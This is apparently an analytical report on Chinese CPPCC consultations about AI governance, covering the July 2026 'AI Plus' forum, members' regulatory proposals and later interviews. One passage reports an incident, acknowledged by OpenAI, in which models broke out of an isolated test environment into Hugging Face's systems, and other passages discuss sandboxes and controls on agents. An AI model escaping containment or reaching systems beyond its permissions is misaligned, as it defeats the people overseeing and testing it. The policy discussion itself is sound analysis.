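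This advice contains some tension. DeepSeek grew out of a private investment fund and had received little public attention before its models succeeded. If Hangzhou's lesson is that companies innovate well when they choose their own projects, closer alignment with national priorities could hinder them. The team may have seen no conflict, since a government can set broad aims and let companies choose the projects, but it did not say how to keep those roles separate.

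Zhu's trip came shortly before the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025, where Xi called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Xi also asked for new AI laws and risk monitoring, as CSET noted. The CPPCC's account of the Hangzhou trip contains no such requests, and no public source connects the trip to the session.

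### Other consultations between 2021 and early 2026

A survey trip normally leads to a consultative meeting, but none is known to have resulted from the Hangzhou trip. Apart from the April 2024 seminar, no forum, expert consultation or special consultative session devoted to AI is known to have taken place between the forums of December 2020 and July 2026.

Such a meeting may still have taken place. The 29th biweekly forum of the current National Committee met on the day Zhu's trip began, and the CPPCC (2025) reported that its subject was domestic demand. The July 2026 forum on AI was the 48th, and one or more of the eighteen between them could have dealt with AI. The Hangzhou findings probably didn't go to the July 2026 forum, which met more than 15 months after the trip. The gap was about three months in 2020 and four weeks in 2024, and AI changes too fast for findings to stay current for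 15 months.

The closest thing to a follow-up was a consultation meeting on 13 May 2025 about using science and technology to develop new quality productive forces. Nearly 100 members attended, and 24 members and experts spoke, which is typical of a special consultative session. The government sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who far outranks the vice-ministers who usually answer at a biweekly forum. According to Xinhua's *Wang Huning highlights role of sci-tech innovation in driving high-quality development* (2025), Zhang emphasised using AI to strengthen the real economy and coordinating AI development with the digital transformation of industry.

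This meeting came a month after Hangzhou and fits the team's wish for practical results, so it may well have drawn on Zhu's material. But it covered innovation as a whole. Wang Huning reportedly spoke about core technologies, industry, education and international cooperation, and did not mention AI by name. Xinhua did not mention Hangzhou either. A remote seminar on 11 July 2025 is even less likely to have drawn on the material, since the CPPCC (2025) gave its subject as the integration of culture with science and technology.

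### Public lectures on AI

The CPPCC also holds public science lectures, in which one member explains a subject to an audience of several hundred and takes their questions. The lectures are meant to teach rather than to put suggestions to ministries, but they are easily mistaken for consultations because members give them and vice-chairpersons often attend.

Zhu Songchun gave a lecture on general AI in Beijing in February 2024 to more than 800 people, including students and researchers. It was the third in a series, after lectures on life sciences and quantum information. Zhang (2024), in *CPPCC hosts science lecture on general AI*, reported that the audience's concerns about outside attacks on AI systems and about how people would control them led to a lively discussion, but did not report Zhu's answers. The published account of this public lecture still contains more about the control of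 AI than the published account of the seminar two months later.

Zhou Zhihua, a CPPCC member and vice-president of Nanjing University, spoke on 30 May 2025 about the development of AI and how to train people for the field. More than 700 people came. The CPPCC (2025) described the lecture as a way of carrying out the central leadership's instructions on popularising science.

On 1 June 2026 Wong Kam-fai, a member from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lectured to more than 600 people on AI and the economy. He covered the history of the field, large models, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and China's advantages in putting AI Plus into practice. He also discussed how to deal with "AI-related challenges", which the CPPCC (2026) did not list, and how to improve the public's understanding of AI. The CPPCC held its forum on AI Plus two months later, but in its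 account of the lecture it did not describe the talk as preparation for the forum.

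## The July 2026 forum on the "AI Plus" initiative

The CPPCC held its fourth known consultative meeting on AI on 31 July 2026. The leadership had already adopted the "AI Plus" policy, so members advised on how to carry it out more deeply. The official account of the meeting includes measures against AI's risks, unlike the account of the 2024 meeting.

### What "AI Plus" sets out to do

The government promised again to promote AI Plus in its March 2025 work report, and many CPPCC members brought proposals on it to that month's plenary session, according to Xinhua's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025). In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI Plus in a policy document, which China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2025) summarised. By 2027 China is to combine AI closely with six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare,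 governance and international cooperation. The uptake of AI agents and of smart devices such as connected cars and AI phones should pass 70 percent by then and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

These figures measure how widely people use AI, and there is no matching figure for safety. An official who has to meet them has a much clearer reason to speed up adoption than to slow it down when something looks dangerous.

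The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for carrying out AI Plus in full. Two weeks before the forum, speakers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai were still presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) quoted a description of AI from the conference as "a key variable to drive high-quality economic growth".

### The meeting of 31 July

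Wang Huning presided over the meeting, the 48th biweekly forum of the 14th National Committee. Six vice-chairpersons attended: Hu Chunhua, Wang Yong, Gao Yunlong, Chen Wu, Wang Dongfeng and Zhu Yongxin. Wang Yong and Zhu had led the survey trips to AI companies in 2024 and 2025.

According to the CPPCC, Wang Huning called AI Plus a major strategic decision by the Party's Central Committee. He asked members to concentrate on independent innovation in AI, its use across industries, and the prevention of its risks. He wanted research and suggestions on underlying support systems (he did not define these, but probably meant chips, computing power and data), wider and deeper applications, regulatory frameworks, and an open environment for innovation. He also asked the scientists and entrepreneurs among the members to do more to advance AI Plus themselves.

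Risk was now one of the chairman's three priorities, though the other two were still about building and using more AI.

Twelve members spoke. Neither the CPPCC nor any known Chinese report names them or attributes any proposal to an individual. The CPPCC published only what they agreed on. They wanted better policy and industrial planning, widespread use of AI, and a coordinated approach to traditional, emerging and future industries. They also wanted a balance between development and security, better regulation, regular risk monitoring and early warning, protection of the "bottom line of AI security", and more international cooperation.

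Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries responsible for science and for industry briefed the members on their work and discussed it with them. The CPPCC didn't report what the officials said or whether they accepted any suggestions.

All three bodies plan, fund or promote technology, although the two ministries also work on AI ethics. The CPPCC's list does not include the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees public generative AI services, or the Ministry of Public Security. If the list is complete, the main regulator was not present when members asked for better regulation and early warning.

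### What the safety measures could mean

"Better regulation" could mean a new law, changes to existing rules or stricter inspections. According to a Xinhua commentary on 19 July, the amended Cybersecurity Law already covered AI, and separate rules dealt with AI-altered media and generative AI. The CPPCC did not report which gaps the members saw.

Risk monitoring means watching AI systems for signs of danger, and early warning means alerting someone before the harm spreads. "Regular" suggests a permanent system rather than an occasional campaign or a single check before a product goes on sale. Such a system needs information from developers, a list of signs that count as dangerous, and an authority that must act on an alert. The published account covers none of these, so an early warning could be anything from a monthly bulletin to an order to shut a model down.

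It also matters whether the monitors would look inside AI companies or only at finished products. Six days before the forum, scholars met in Beijing to discuss AI ethics. A report on the panel, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026), described an incident that OpenAI had recently acknowledged. During an internal evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during internal testing, monitors who watched only products on the market could not have foreseen it.

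Zeng Yi of Renmin University told the same panel that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. He concluded that many risks had yet to surface, which doesn't quite follow, since some of the missing behaviours may never appear in models. But the finding is a good reason not to build an early-warning system around a fixed list of known problems. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist who also spoke, warned that combining opaque generative models with agents that can act creates constant risks to safety in production and makes it less clear who is responsible. The panel was not a CPPCC event, but it shows that specific dangers were being discussed publicly in Beijing that week. None of them appears in the CPPCC's account of the forum.

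The "bottom line" (底线) is a minimum that officials should not trade away for growth. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the phrase could apply to a factory robot that injures someone, the theft of a model, or a threat to the state. Xinhua wrote in its commentary that a "trusted" AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and added that this was not meant to shackle development. Neither Xinhua nor the CPPCC gave an example of a capability or use that would cross the line, so companies can't tell whether they are near it.

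Members wanted to use "multilateral platforms" to promote a fair and equitable global governance system, but the CPPCC did not report which platforms they meant. Candidates include the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the latter's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and CCTV listed China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories.

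The choice of platform would affect what kind of safety agreement is possible. Xinhua described the new organisation's purpose as helping developing countries develop AI faster and close the gap with richer ones. That aim is worthwhile, but it differs from agreeing limits on the most advanced models. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, belongs to the UN but was not among the new organisation's founders named by CCTV.

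### How closely the members followed Xi

Xi Jinping had given two major speeches on AI in the preceding 15 months. He gave the first at the Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025, after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* has the Chinese report and an English translation. Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted the state to support AI through taxation, government procurement and intellectual property policy, and to teach it at every level of education. He also called the risks unprecedented.

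Xi addressed an international audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He made four points, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he told governments to guard against misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He added that the faster the technology moves, the more promptly they must improve their measures against losing control of it. He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others. Xinhua's commentary linked this objection to technology barriers, so "security" in the speech is partly about trade.

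| Subject | Xi, April 2025 | Xi, July 2026 | Members, 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Upgrade traditional industries; open up emerging and future ones | Upgrade traditional industries, grow emerging ones, plan ahead for future ones | The same three aims in the same order as in Shanghai |
| Rules | Laws, policies, norms for use and ethical standards | Laws and regulations | Better regulatory measures |
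| Monitoring | Technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | The same three elements | Regular risk monitoring and early warning |
| Bottom line | Not in the published account | Build a firm safety bottom line | Safeguard the bottom line of AI security |
| Control | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | AI must always remain under human control | Not in the published account |
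| World governance | A framework with broad consensus | A just and equitable system, with an important role for the UN | A fair and equitable system, through multilateral platforms |

Almost everything in the last column comes from the two columns before it. Wang Huning's opening remarks also closely follow the April 2025 text, in which Xi credited the Central Committee with better top-level design and a comprehensive, systematic leap in China's AI strength. Wang repeated both points in nearly the same terms.

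The only possible addition on safety in the members' summary is the word "regular". The summary does not mention human control, misuse, or emergency response, the part of Xi's system that deals with accidents after they happen.

CPPCC staff had to compress twelve speeches into a few sentences, and Xi's phrases were the safest way to do that. The gaps therefore don't imply disagreement with him, and the close match isn't good evidence that the members had nothing of their own to contribute. The comparison is better evidence of the official agenda. Between the 2024 seminar and this forum, risk returned to the published accounts and Xi twice put risk prevention near the centre of AI policy. AI also became more capable and more dangerous in that time, so members may have had their own reasons to raise the subject.

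### Liu Jiaqiang's speech of 24 June

Five weeks before the forum, Liu Jiaqiang presented a much more specific plan to the CPPCC's Standing Committee. He was one of 14 speakers at a meeting on economic and social development in general. He spoke on behalf of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, the smaller party that had earlier called for a crackdown on illegal face-recognition systems.

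In the extracts that People's Daily printed, Liu argued that governance was lagging behind a fast-moving technology. He wanted a dedicated AI law to settle AI's legal status, the limits of each party's responsibility and the principles of regulation. Ministries would add narrower rules for areas that change quickly, with requirements graded by how people use the technology. This partly answers the objection, raised on the 2020 survey trip, that a rigid early law would stifle innovation, because legislators could keep the law general and leave fast-changing details to rules that are easier to amend.

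Liu also proposed a national technical platform for safety testing, risk monitoring and algorithm registration, which would give local regulators practical tools. He wanted those regulators to have dedicated posts, specialist recruits and regular training as well. His proposal specifies who would do the monitoring and with what tools, details missing from the forum's summary. It does not specify whether developers would have to submit a model before releasing it, or what would happen to a model that failed.

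Liu proposed that major companies set up independent ethics review bodies. A body that a company appoints and pays is not very independent, and the extracts contain no safeguard against this. One possible model is the outside supervision that China's privacy law requires of the largest platforms. Liu also proposed that industry associations set standards, and called for a system to certify companies and publicise those that break their commitments.

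His last proposal was to extend standardised "regulatory sandboxes" in the government's AI pilot zones, such as those in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under the supervision of a regulator, which tolerates some errors. The method suits products whose failures have only local effects, such as a delivery robot on a fixed route. It is harder to apply to a general model that could copy itself or reach outside systems, because the safety of the test depends on keeping the model contained.

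Two other speakers addressed parts of the same problem. He Zhimin, speaking for the China Association for Promoting Democracy, asked for guidelines on where developers get their training data and for clearer rules on who owns what AI produces. Jiang Guangping wanted platform companies to negotiate with workers over the algorithms used to manage them.

Xinhua summarized Liu's speech in a single sentence about shared governance and the orderly development of the AI industry. It omitted the law, the testing platform, the ethics bodies and the sandboxes. From that sentence alone, Liu's speech would seem as vague as the twelve July speeches do. Some of those speeches may well have been as detailed as his, and the CPPCC Daily's usual extracts could show this if they come to light.

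### August to December 2026

No special report to the leadership, leader's instruction or ministry reply on the July forum is public. No later CPPCC consultation devoted to AI is known as of early December.

The Chairperson's Council met on 24 August and approved a report on the CPPCC's work in the first half of the year, which ended before the forum. Xinhua reported that Wang asked at the meeting for more research on new quality productive forces and technological self-reliance. It also reported that at the council's 24 September meeting he discussed advanced manufacturing, basic research and education, and that the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, gave a talk on expanding and improving universities. Neither account mentions AI by name. Both meetings had broad agendas, so this is only weak evidence that the forum's results had not been followed up.

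On 9 September, Science and Technology Daily published figures from the CPPCC's spokesman, Hu Henglu, for the year so far. Members had attended consultative meetings 3,214 times, taken part in inspections and survey trips 534 times, and submitted research, proposals and other written advice 3,905 times. These totals cover every subject and count a member once for each occasion. Hu did not give a separate figure for AI.

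He said more about plans. Over the five years to 2030, the CPPCC intends to run research projects across its special committees on a few large, long-term questions, including how advances in frontier technology will change society and how China should adapt its education and training to the development of AI. These projects would give members more time than a three-hour forum, and the organisers could include the loss of human control under the question about society.

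The following week, People's Daily (人民日报), the Party's main newspaper, began a series of interviews on AI with CPPCC members. It interviewed five of them on 17 September in *以人为本 普惠发展（议政·委员说AI①）* (2026). The interviews are separate from the forum and do not indicate that any of the five had spoken there, but they give specific meaning to several of the forum's phrases.

Xi had spoken in Shanghai of "internal" and "derivative" risks without listing them. Xu Xiaolan, a vice-chair of the China Zhi Gong Party, another of the smaller parties, told the newspaper that the internal risks include opaque algorithms, biased models and breaches of ethics, and that the derivative ones include deepfakes, misuse and manipulation by AI. Xu wanted a monitoring platform that could detect algorithms running out of control, tampered data and malicious content. Xu also proposed standards for when a large model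 or robot may enter the market, how to test and operate it, and when it must be withdrawn, the last of which would come closest of any of these proposals to an enforceable bottom line.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued that the main problem had shifted from models producing bad output to agents taking bad actions. He proposed limiting each agent's permissions, data and tools, requiring a person to confirm its key actions, and making sure that people can audit it, intervene and stop it. This advice is practical and fits the OpenAI incident well. The confirmation step is its weak point, because if most of the country is using agents by 2027, people will face many requests for approval and will be tempted to approve them without checking. Zhou also proposed using AI to police AI, which his company could profit from.

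The other three said less about danger. Cheng Kai, who chairs the China Disabled Persons' Federation, asked developers to involve disabled people from the start, and warned that smart aids could benefit only a few if elderly and rural users miss out. Xu Lijin, who heads a robotics company, focused on chips, operating systems and the problem of too many firms making the same product. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist, pointed to the scale of use. In March, Chinese users and companies were using more than 140 trillion tokens a day (a token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes). He said the question was now how people can control AI and make it benefit the many. His practical examples, such as 5,000 training places for developing countries, came from Xi's Shanghai speech.

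By 19 November the series had reached its third instalment, People's Daily's *让人工智能更好赋能教育变革（议政·委员说AI③）* (2026), which covers how AI can help to change education. This topic is close to one of the research subjects Hu had announced in September.

The AI law that Liu had asked for was still under discussion that month. Beijing News reported on a seminar in Beijing organised by the city branch of another smaller party, the China National Democratic Construction Association. The legal scholar Yu Fei called for systematic legislation to replace scattered rules and clarify liability. Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, thought it too early to treat AI as a legal person. He advised lawmakers to treat it as a product, with liability for defects and stricter rules where the risk is higher.
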